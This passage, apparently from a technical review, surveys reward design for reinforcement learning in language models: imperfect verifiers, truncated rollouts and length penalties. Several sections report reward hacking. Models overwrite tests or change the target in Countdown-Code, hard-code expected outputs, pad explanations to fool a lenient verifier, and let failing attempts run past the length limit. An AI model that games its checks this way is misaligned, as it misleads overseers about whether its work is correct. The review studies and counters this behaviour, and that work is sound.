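Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations, using only the constraint reward. The average constraint score on IFBench, a benchmark of checkable instructions, rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

Their remedy, CALIF, uses the model as it was before reinforcement learning to estimate whether a response still answers the request. For each prompt, the old model writes one answer with the constraint and one without it. It then computes the average log-probability of each answer's tokens given the request alone, and the two averages set the ends of a range. A new response that satisfies a constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if its own average falls within the range. If its average is above the range, the response loses its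 whole reward, because rewarding probability without a ceiling produced repetitive text. With CALIF, the constraint score rose to only 34.64, but the quality rating was 4.59. The method thus gave up more than half the gain in constraint-following to keep the answers as good as before.

### Does training tolerate a faulty verifier or amplify its faults?

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, identify two conflicting accounts in this literature. In the first, RLVR tolerates verifier errors, and any reward hacking was already present in the starting model. In the second, training amplifies reward hacking.

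There is a mathematical argument for inheritance. If training maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, then at the optimum any two outputs with the same reward keep their original relative probability. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are right, 10% are wrong but accepted, and 60% are rejected. With a very weak penalty, training removes almost all the rejected outputs and leaves 75% right and 25% wrong. A quarter of the accepted outputs are still wrong, as before training, but the model now produces these errors two and a half times as often.

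An experiment with real test suites supports this account. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in advance and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks. Half of the runs used the original tests, about three per task, and half used a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks. The upper confidence limit on this gap was 0.75 points, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set for a meaningful loss.

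Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set, Zhang judged 47.57% to be genuinely wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests. But the share of false positives among rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. An 800-step follow-up with two other model families also found no growth, although it could easily have missed a moderate rise in one of them. All of the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

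*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment of the same name in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for the solution and another with the test, and it can edit both. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate program records whether the model solved the original problem.

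Under reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. One, Qwen2.5-3B, changed the target to a number it could reach. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, filtered only by whether they passed the test. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated, but after reinforcement learning two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B's cheating rate stayed near zero.

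The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers showed the models some of the tests and used a language model to look for solutions that merely hard-coded the expected results. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of these rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards. Countdown-Code therefore supports part of each account, because the fine-tuning data introduced the cheating and reinforcement learning turned it from a rare behaviour into the normal one.

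Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse why ordinary training can change the mix of right and wrong answers among those the verifier accepts. If p is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then accuracy is p(1 − q). Accuracy falls when q rises fast enough to outweigh the growth in p. One reason q can rise is that accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training reinforces them more strongly when they are more common. In a simple simulation, accuracy improved when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and fell throughout when it started at 0.5.

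They also tested a small language model on a digit-replacement task with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so an answer copied from the hint passed. The model first learned from examples, half with correct answers and half with copied hints. After GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. About half would have been correct if training had preserved the equal mix.

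Li and colleagues propose that the outcome depends partly on how many problems have the same wrong answer accepted. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the right answer to each problem and one wrong one. Because all the problems share the network's parameters, training on one affects the answers to the others. If the verifier accepts 17 for every problem, each success with 17 makes it more likely on the rest. If it accepts 17 for only one problem, training on the other 63 makes 17 less likely. At the start, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. This fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer. When all the problems had the same one, it ended at 16.0% on average, but individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. Under GRPO the difference was much larger, with a fall of about 10 points for different wrong answers and a rise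 of 66 for a shared one. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on whether the problems shared a wrong answer.

This explanation could reconcile the results of the larger studies. Overwriting the test works on every Countdown-Code problem, and listing the trains works on every train task, but a bug that passes one MBPP task's tests usually earns no reward on the next task. Li and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis because they have not measured the effect in a language model and their network has only about 100,000 parameters.

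A checker's errors may do serious harm even when a model cannot exploit them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of errors that a model can exploit. A 4-billion-parameter model had to name the features that led an access-control rule to allow or block an action, and a program computed exactly which features mattered. Training on the exact score raised the model's score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. One faulty verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Trained on that verifier, the model padded its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three mattered. Its score from the faulty verifier was 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667.

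The true score still fell to 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs where the verifier misread each feature at random 15% of the time, even though random noise gave the model nothing to exploit. With ten features, about 80% of outputs contained at least one misreading, so this is far more noise than flipping 15% of pass-or-fail results. Padding again reduced accuracy in all ten replication runs on other software, but by 0.017 to 0.096 relative to exact rewards, compared with 0.218 in the original runs.

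### Finding and correcting the errors

Developers can find some checker errors before training by fuzzing, which means testing a program with many generated inputs designed to expose its faults. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied fuzzing to verifiers. A deliberately careless maths checker, which took the first number in the response as the answer, accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. Ray also tested math-verify, a widely used open-source checker, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten mentioned the correct value in prose without presenting it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format a developer requires. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all responses, against 90% for math-verify.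 The study shows that loopholes exist and how to close them, but it doesn't measure how much they harm training, because Ray did not train a language model.

For code, Zhang's audit needs only 16 solutions per task from the untrained model. It counts how many pass the original tests but fail the larger set. This leakiness score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of reward that later went to false positives. The 18 worst test suites out of 250 accounted for about half of the false positives. Li and colleagues' results suggest giving priority to errors that recur across tasks. In their multiplication experiment, removing a shared error left accuracy 8 points higher than removing the same number of scattered errors, and 38 points higher at a faster learning rate.

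Training data can need checking too. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero during reinforcement learning and the model solved about 78% of problems, the best result of any remedy they tried. Penalising detected tampering kept cheating below 20% and let real performance recover. A strict instruction not to modify the tests stopped most of the cheating, but real performance fell to zero. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead adds a reward learned from human demonstrations. On Countdown-Code, this made accuracy nearly match that from training on the true reward, with little cheating, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

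A second model can catch false negatives by rechecking rejected answers, which adds little training time. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model used this way raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. But a more accurate verifier does not always help much. One that classified answers far more accurately than math-verify improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

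If the false positive rate α and the false negative rate β are known, the reward can be corrected by subtracting α and dividing by 1 − α − β. The corrected reward equals the true reward on average, but the division also magnifies the noise. In GRPO, the correction has to come after the advantages are computed, because the normalisation would otherwise cancel it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose this correction and a more stable version that needs only β, which they estimate during training by sending some rejected answers to a second verifier. With artificial false negatives, the stable version scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, but with real verifiers the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points. Neither version has been tested on errors that a model can exploit.

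Finding exploitable errors in a verifier requires information from outside it. Moya and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong, or even whether any are. The verifier would return the same rewards whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, so training would proceed identically and produce the same record.

Their remedy is to check a sample of accepted answers and train the model away from the errors found, leaving out any part of that correction that would slow the growth in acceptance. In the digit task, checking every accepted answer raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2%, and checking a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. However, the checks were always right and the model kept making the same easily recognised mistake, two advantages that a developer auditing long proofs or large code changes would not have.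 In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, preventing a collapse required replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger.

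## What should the reward be when an answer runs out of room?

Developers set a maximum length for rollouts because long ones take a lot of compute and delay the rest of the batch. In the simplest set-up, every rollout has to finish before the software can update the model. *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent project on training with very long outputs, describes a batch in which 80% of the outputs stay within 64,000 tokens but all of them wait for the longest, at 128,000. The project reduced the wait by generating outputs in segments, so that finished outputs went straight to training while unfinished ones continued in the next step. With a limit of 64,000 tokens and four segments, a step took 601 seconds instead of 1,240.

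The limits vary widely. *PAEC* (2026), a study of reasoning training on a small computing budget, stopped at 3,072 tokens. JetBrains allowed the Thinking variant of Mellum 2 a total of 40,960 tokens, and Du and colleagues went up to 128,000.

When a rollout reaches the token limit, the software truncates it, often in the middle of a sentence. A truncated maths rollout usually has no final answer, so the default is to score it as wrong. *DAPO* points out that this can punish sound reasoning purely for its length. If a correct solution needs 21,000 tokens and the limit is 20,480, it gets the same −1 as a wrong answer, and the update makes every step of it less likely.

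### Scoring it as a failure

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open reasoning models, analyses what this default rewards. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a truncated one,

average reward = share of rollouts that finish × accuracy of those that finish

A model can therefore raise its reward by reasoning better or just by finishing more often. Suppose 60% of its rollouts finish and 70% of those are right, which gives an average reward of 0.42. If it learns to write less, so that 90% finish but only 60% of those are right, the average rises to 0.54.

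Something like this happened when Skywork trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At the start, about 40% of rollouts were truncated. Over the first 100 steps, that share dropped sharply and overall accuracy rose, but the accuracy of the finished answers fell. After that, their accuracy slowly rose too. The early fall doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned worse, because hard problems that used to run over the limit now produced finished answers, and those were presumably wrong more often than the rest.

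The shorter answers did no lasting harm. The model was about as accurate on the 2024 AIME as before this stage when tested with a limit of 32,000 tokens, but its average answer had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. When Skywork raised the training limit in later stages, length and accuracy rose together. Scoring truncated rollouts as failures thus taught the model to finish within the limit, and it could still learn to use a higher limit later.

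### Leaving it out

Overlong filtering removes truncated rollouts from the training loss. Their advantage is set to zero, so the model learns nothing from them, good or bad. The details matter, because a truncated rollout can still influence the others through the group's mean and standard deviation. Take a group of four attempts in which one is right, one is wrong and two hit the limit:

| Treatment of the truncated rollouts | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if truncated |
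|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Counted in the group's average, then left out | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Left out before the average is taken | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The difference between the last two rows is clearer in a group with two right answers and two truncated ones. If the truncated answers count in the average, the right answers still get an advantage of 1, which rewards finishing. If they don't, only two identical rewards remain, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

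Under the last treatment, the model is in effect trained to maximise the accuracy of the answers it finishes. It can do that by reasoning better or by letting attempts that would probably fail run past the limit, where they are not penalised. Skywork tested all three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter model with the 8,000-token limit. When truncated rollouts were left out before averaging, finished answers became more accurate, but the share of truncated rollouts rose steadily and overall training accuracy fell. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes this as apparently a form of reward hacking. Leaving truncated rollouts out after averaging gave results between the other two. With room for 32,000 tokens, all three models had the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME, so Skywork kept the default, which produced shorter answers.

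Filtering can also leave too little data to train on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a run in which many good rollouts reached the length limit. Filtering removed most of the batch, and the few rollouts left in each group rarely differed in reward. The reward plateaued, and the training loss didn't show why. The remedy was to raise the limit so that the good rollouts could finish.

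### Penalising it gradually

*DAPO*'s other proposal, soft overlong punishment, starts before the limit. If L is the length of the rollout, the maximum is 20,480 tokens and the penalty band covers the last 4,096, the term added to the reward is

- 0, if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if L is over 20,480

A rollout of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the band, so its penalty is (16,384 − 18,432) / 4,096 = −0.5. With the basic rewards of 1 and −1 in *DAPO*, a correct answer of that length scores 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5.

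| Length in tokens | Penalty | Total if correct | Total if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 or fewer | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17,408 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 18,432 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 19,456 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1.75 |
| 20,480 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With a plain limit, a correct answer of 20,480 tokens earns full reward, and one that needs a single token more counts as a failure. The band makes most of this drop gradual, so the model starts losing reward for length while its answers still finish. A correct answer never scores below a wrong one, whatever their lengths.

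The penalty rises steeply, though. Each token in the band lowers the reward by about 0.00024, while a percentage point of accuracy adds 0.02, enough to offset about 82 extra tokens. Continuing from the start of the band to the end increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. On a problem the model can't solve, the best policy is to give a wrong answer before the band starts, for a reward of −1, instead of searching until the limit, for −2.

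The soft penalty can still punish sound reasoning. A correct answer of 20,000 tokens earns about 0.12. If the other three answers in its group are short, two correct and one wrong, the average reward is 0.28, so the long correct answer gets a negative advantage. The soft penalty makes the pressure to finish more gradual, but it begins 4,096 tokens sooner.

### Does special treatment help?

The best-known evidence is *DAPO*'s own series of experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, a model that had not yet been trained to reason. Each row adds one technique to those above it:

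| Training method | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Basic GRPO | 30 |
| + overlong filtering | 36 |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + soft overlong punishment | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token, not every rollout | 42 |
| + discarding groups with uniform results | 50 |

The score rose 6 points when filtering was added and 3 points when soft punishment was added. But the techniques were added in one fixed order, so these figures don't isolate what each contributes. Both address truncation, so soft punishment might have produced some of the 6-point gain if it had been added first. There is no result for soft punishment without filtering. The test also has only 30 problems, so 3 points is about one problem.

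It isn't obvious how filtering and soft punishment fit together, since a rollout left out of the loss cannot be penalised. Later developers have read *DAPO* differently. Du and colleagues treat the two techniques as alternatives, while JetBrains combines them.

Later evidence is mixed. Cursor saw no benefit from filtering out over-limit rollouts in small-scale tests for Composer 2 and kept them in the loss. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives no figures for this, but it cites two studies of filtering. According to one, filtering helps with short and medium answers but does little for long reasoning. According to the other, it makes outputs grow too fast.

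Cursor cites *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for the finding on long reasoning, but the result appears, in nearly the same words, in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of common reinforcement learning techniques. That paper reports training Qwen3-8B and its base model with limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 20,000 tokens, with and without filtering. Filtering helped substantially at 8,000 tokens, but the benefit mostly disappeared at 20,000. The paper attributes this to the kind of rollout that was truncated. At the lower limit, many were long but reasonable attempts, so scoring them as wrong gave the model a misleading training signal. At the higher limit, more of them were repetitive text that would never have ended, which arguably deserves a low score.

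*Tricks or Traps?* also found that, in the instruction-tuned version of the model, endless repetition made up a growing share of truncated outputs during training, and that filtering reduced this share. The paper suggests that filtering helps a model learn when to stop. But the measure is a share of truncated outputs, so it would also fall if filtering let more sound answers run over the limit, even if the number of repetitive outputs stayed the same.

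*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), on a 7-billion-parameter maths and coding model from Nvidia, reports a similar pattern. Filtering helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but training without it did better at 32,000. Skywork's result fits this pattern less well, since filtering brought no gain at 8,000 tokens. However, Skywork tested its models with a much higher token limit than it used in training, and a model that has learned to fit its answers into 8,000 tokens loses that advantage when the test allows 32,000.

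In *UloRL*, Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, with output limits of up to 128,000 tokens. They found that filtering out over-limit answers made outputs lengthen rapidly, which they considered undesirable. Soft punishment did about as well as scoring over-limit answers as wrong, so they chose the simpler rule and gave those answers a reward of 0. They publish no figures for either comparison.

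*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found the same growth in coding models. The more truncated outputs it filtered, the faster length rose towards the limit, and filtering 30% of them sped up growth nearly as much as filtering all of them. Filtering all truncated outputs gave a quick early improvement followed by a decline. The paper's preferred rule filters a truncated output only if it meets further conditions, which exclude incorrect answers and repetitive text. This was more stable than filtering all or none and ended with better performance. The rule fits the explanation in *Tricks or Traps?* because it protects promising work that ran out of room and still penalises endless repetition.

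Filtering out truncated rollouts seems most useful when the limit is low and many of them are sound. But under those conditions, filtering also discards the most data, and a model benefits most from exceeding the limit. When the limit is generous, there is little evidence for doing anything more elaborate than scoring a truncated answer as wrong.

### Combining a soft band with filtering

Mellum 2 combines both of *DAPO*'s techniques in one rule. Kojic and colleagues report that the reward is unchanged until a rollout enters a buffer zone just below the length limit. Inside the zone, the reward moves linearly from the verifier's score to a fixed floor, and rollouts that exceed the limit are dropped from the loss. The rule is meant to avoid training on rollouts that merely ran out of room, while keeping the signal from shorter ones.

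Kojic and colleagues say that both parts follow *DAPO*, but the arithmetic differs. *DAPO* subtracts the same penalty from right and wrong answers, so a right answer stays 2 points ahead of a wrong one of the same length. In Mellum 2, the rewards for right and wrong answers approach the same floor, so the verifier's judgement matters less as the answer gets longer. If the floor were 0 and the verifier gave 1 or 0, a right answer would lead by 1 at the start of the zone, by 0.5 in the middle and by nothing at the end.

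The rule also gives nearly the floor reward to a correct answer that finishes just below the limit. That reward will usually be below the group's average, so the update makes the answer less likely. A rollout that runs over the limit receives no update. The band trains the model to stop well before the limit, but once a rollout is near the end of the band, finishing is penalized more than running over. The report does not test the combination against either part alone, so it's unclear whether this matters in practice.

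### Changing the limit during training

Sometimes the length limit matters more than how the reward treats answers that exceed it. Du and colleagues trained the same model with four different limits, counting over-limit answers as wrong. The model scored 70.9 on the 2025 AIME before this training, and afterward scored 73.5 with a limit of 32,000 tokens, 79.9 with 64,000, 81.6 with 96,000 and 82.8 with 128,000. They attribute the small gain at 32,000 to the model already being strong at that length. Doubling the limit to 64,000 added another 6.4 points, and doubling it again added 2.9.

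Developers can save computing time by starting with a low limit on answer length and raising it later. Skywork compared a run limited to 16,000 tokens throughout with one limited to 8,000 for the first 540 steps and 16,000 afterwards. Both reached about 60% on the 2024 AIME, and the staged run saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* raised the limit for maths from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, 24,000 and then 32,000. The model's scores fell during the first stage and then recovered almost to their starting level, but skipping that stage led to worse results later, perhaps because the model had not learned to compress its reasoning before the limit rose.

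Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, tightened and loosened the limit in repeated cycles. An answer earns 1 only if it is correct and appears within the current limit, and anything else earns 0. In the main version, the limit at training step t is

limit = 12,288 + 4,096 × cos(2πt / 640)

The length limit starts at 16,384 tokens, falls to 8,192 by step 320 and returns to 16,384 by step 640. The tight limit is meant to make the model drop redundant reasoning, and the looser one then to give it room to explore.

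They ran three cycles on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Before training, it scored 28.2% on the 2024 AIME, and its answers averaged 12,333 tokens. At the end of the three tightening phases, it scored 33.3%, 38.1% and 40.4%, with averages of 8,065, 7,266 and 7,093 tokens. After the last loosening phase, it scored 43.6% with an average of 10,049 tokens. The word "wait", often a sign that a model is checking its work, became rarer when the limit tightened and more common when it loosened.

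Some of the improvement probably comes from fitting answers within the token limit, since the tests also cut answers off at 16,384 tokens and the original model often wrote nearly that much. A fairer comparison is with a model that Wen and colleagues trained in the usual two stages, first at 8,000 tokens and then at 16,000. It scored 42.8% with 10,453 tokens, so the cycles added less than a point. On the 2025 AIME the gap was 1.3 points. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the cycles scored half a point lower than its two-stage counterpart on the 2024 AIME and 4.6 points higher on the 2025 one, with about 14% to 15% fewer tokens.

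Accuracy dropped sharply as the limit fell in cycles of 320 or 480 steps, but only mildly in slower cycles of 640 steps. The model's output length lagged 100 to 200 steps behind the limit. If the limit falls faster than the model can adapt, more of its answers are cut off and scored as failures, including many that would have been correct.

### Agents that run out of time

An agent's run can hit a limit on tokens, turns or clock time. Unlike a maths answer with no final number, a truncated run can still succeed, because the verifier can test the files the agent edited. For example, an agent that fixes a bug at turn 30 but then keeps rerunning the same command until it hits a 100-turn limit would still pass the tests.

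A software agent might fix a bug, then take 70 pointless turns and hit a limit before submitting its work. If the verifier scores the files as they stand, the run succeeds, and training reinforces the pointless turns along with the fix. Counting every run that hits a limit as a failure discourages both. DeepSWE, an open software agent that Agentica and Together AI released in 2025, excludes from the loss any run that hits a limit on context length, steps or time. The agent then earns credit only for runs that it ends itself, which encourages it to decide when the work is finished and submit it.

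The case for filtering is strongest for time limits, because a slow server or test suite can use up the time through no fault of the agent. It is weaker for step limits, which agents more often reach because they are stuck or repeating the same steps. Hard tasks also take more steps, so filtering removes more of the failures on the tasks where the agent most needs to improve. With filtering, as in Skywork's experiment, an agent that is about to fail would do better to keep going until the limit than to submit a bad fix.

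## How can a reward shorten reasoning without losing accuracy?

Length limits affect only the longest outputs, but reasoning models also waste tokens on easy questions. When Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, asked a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model how much 1 + 1 is, it wrote more than a page before answering. A plain success reward doesn't discourage this, because a correct answer gets the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Developers therefore add a term that increases the reward for shorter answers at any length, hoping to reduce token use without losing accuracy.

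The designs differ in what they compare an answer's length with: the other answers to the same problem, a length stated in the prompt, a fixed target, or an allowance that depends on how hard the problem is. They also differ in whether a wrong answer loses reward for being long.

Reinforcement learning usually raises accuracy even without a length penalty. A model trained with a penalty can therefore be more accurate than it was before training, but less accurate than the same training would have made it without the penalty. Some of the best-known results include only the comparison with the model before training.

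### Comparing answers to the same problem

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2025, was an early example. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, give its length term as

0.5 − (L − Lmin) / (Lmax − Lmin)

where L is the answer's length and Lmin and Lmax are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. A right answer receives this term in full, so it gains or loses up to 0.5. A wrong answer receives it only when it is negative. Suppose the right answers in a group have 2,000 and 6,000 tokens and the wrong ones 4,000 and 10,000. With a basic reward of 1 or 0, the right answers score 1.5 and 1, and the wrong ones 0 and −0.5. The longest right answer always stays at least 0.5 ahead of any wrong one.

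Arora and Zanette penalise only right answers. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores

1 − α × σ((L − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to the same problem. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 at the average length. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.9, and one a standard deviation longer scores 0.85.

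Since α is below 1, every right answer receives a higher reward than every wrong one. Arora and Zanette use this to prove that the best policy under the penalty is perfectly accurate, but the proof assumes that the model can learn to answer every problem correctly every time. When success is uncertain, this penalty, like a per-token one, can favour the less accurate approach. Suppose again that a short approach works 80% of the time and a long one 90%, with lengths one standard deviation below and above the average. At α = 0.1 the expected rewards are 0.78 for the short approach and 0.83 for the long one, but at α = 0.4 they are 0.71 and 0.64, so the penalty favours the short approach even though it is less accurate.

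Their experiments show this trade-off. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems. With α = 0.1, its answers on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and accuracy fell by 1%. With α = 0.2, its answers on the 2024 AIME shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and accuracy fell by 2%. Accuracy fell more at α = 0.4, which they attribute to answers shortening too fast for the model to adapt.

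Answers also got shorter with no length penalty (α = 0), so the penalty does not account for all of the shortening. Compared with that run, the run with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on school-level word problems but only 22% fewer on AIME, presumably because the reasoning on easy problems was more redundant.

When Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried this reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell mainly on the easier test, MATH-500, from 83.9% to between 74.4% and 78.1%, depending on α. AIME accuracy went from 28.9% to between 25.0% and 30.2%. They found that the model became too brief on simple questions, and that accuracy fell early in training while the total reward rose. However, they trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and can therefore magnify a length penalty. Arora and Zanette had deliberately left out that division, so the retest may overstate the loss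 of accuracy.

### A length stated in the prompt

A user may want to decide how much reasoning to pay for. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem and used the reward

task reward − α × |target length − actual length|

The task reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003, so missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. The penalty applies to both right and wrong answers, whether they are too short or too long. A right answer that misses its target by 3,500 tokens scores −0.05, slightly less than the 0 given to a wrong answer of exactly the target length.

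This version is called L1-Exact. A second, L1-Max, treats the target length as a maximum. Under L1-Max, a wrong answer scores 0, and a right one scores α × (target − actual) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1. With a target of 2,000 tokens, a right answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.5 and one of 1,000 tokens scores 0.8. A right answer of more than about 3,670 tokens scores 0, the same as a wrong one.

Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with length targets from 100 to 4,000 tokens. On maths, the average length of its answers was within about 3% of the target. Individual answers missed by much more, with a root-mean-square error of 18%, but overshoots and undershoots cancelled in the average. The average error was 21% on general reasoning tests and 41% on general knowledge.

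L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained with a 4,000-token limit and no length instruction, and most of the difference came from AIME. L1-Max matched that baseline. It also did well with very short answers, averaging 46.2% on four maths tests with 720 tokens, against 41.0% with 752 tokens for a non-reasoning Qwen model of the same size. When Liu, Zhou and colleagues applied L1-Max to their own starting model with a target of 4,096 tokens, the average answer shrank from 10,177 tokens to 1,245, but average accuracy fell from 56.9% to 51.4% and AIME accuracy from 28.9% to 20.0%.

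According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver also used this method, training its model with L1-Exact for about 300 steps and then with L1-Max for about 100, with five possible target lengths from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

A larger experiment failed to control length. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ-32B using the L1-Exact formula with the same α and a few fixed targets, from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens in the main run. The length penalty fell only slowly, and the model did not learn to meet its targets. They therefore tested it only with the 10,000-token target. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME and fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on instruction following. The paper gives no token counts for these tests.

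Jaghouar and colleagues say the runs were too short for the penalty to settle, and suggest that a heavier weight might have helped. But with the weight they used, a 10,000-token answer with a target of 2,000 already loses 2.4, more than twice what a correct answer earns, so the short training seems the more likely cause.

### A bonus for staying under a target

Instead of scoring over-limit answers as failures, LASER, the method that Liu, Zhou and colleagues propose, pays a bonus for being both right and short:

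reward = task reward + 0.5 if the answer is right and no longer than the target

The task reward is 1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Only a right answer within the target length earns a further 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The actual limit during training is 16,384 tokens, far above the usual target, so few answers are cut off.

They compared LASER with plain truncation on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model:

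| Training reward | Average accuracy on four maths tests | Average tokens | 2024 AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.9% | 10,177 | 28.9% |
| Truncation at 8,192 | 55.3% | 2,915 | 24.8% |
| Truncation at 4,096 | 49.4% | 1,646 | 19.2% |
| LASER, target 8,192 | 60.2% | 4,509 | 31.5% |
| LASER, target 4,096 | 58.7% | 3,636 | 31.0% |
| LASER, target 2,048 | 57.1% | 2,895 | 29.2% |

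LASER with a target length of 2,048 tokens produced answers of almost the same average length as truncation at 8,192 tokens, but was 1.8 points more accurate overall and 4.4 points more accurate on AIME. Before training, over 75% of the model's AIME answers ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500. Truncation therefore penalised far more right answers on the harder problems.

### Making allowance for difficulty

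A single target length suits some problems better than others. LASER-D, an extension of LASER, sorts problems into easy, medium and hard by how many of the model's attempts succeed. About every 20 training steps, it tests the model on a small sample and sets each class's target to the shortest length that should fit at least one correct answer per problem. This adds about 3.5% to the computation. With a minimum target of 4,096 tokens, LASER-D averaged 60.3% accuracy with 3,520 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME was 34.2%. LASER with a fixed target of 8,192 tokens used 4,509 tokens to reach nearly the same average accuracy.

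Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, apply the same idea to the soft penalty near the length limit. Their base penalty P is 0 up to 14,000 tokens and falls steadily to −1 at 16,000. The reward is

task reward + λ × P

For a correct answer, λ is the share of the eight attempts in its group that were correct, and for a wrong or truncated answer it is 1. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens therefore loses 0.5 if all eight attempts were correct and 0.06 if it was the only correct one.

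They trained ServiceNow's 15-billion-parameter model with this rule and, in a separate run, with λ fixed at 1. Everything else was the same. Average tokens are in brackets:

| Benchmark | Before | Fixed penalty | Difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% (16,600) | 71.7% (11,100) | 78.3% (11,300) |
| GPQA | 68.8% (10,500) | 68.9% (4,500) | 69.8% (5,800) |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 76.4% (3,500) | 75.6% (1,500) | 77.3% (1,900) |
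| LiveCodeBench v5 | 61.4% (14,900) | 67.7% (7,000) | 70.8% (7,400) |

The difficulty-aware penalty was more accurate on every test, though AIME has only 30 problems. Pardinas and colleagues also sorted the AIME problems by how often the fixed-penalty model solved them. On the six hardest, switching to the difficulty-aware penalty raised accuracy from 10% to 22% and lengthened correct answers from about 21,800 tokens to 23,300. On the 19 easiest, correct answers got 6% shorter and accuracy fell from 96% to 94%. Because the sorting used the fixed-penalty model's scores, the hardest group probably includes problems on which that model scored low by chance, which would exaggerate the gain.

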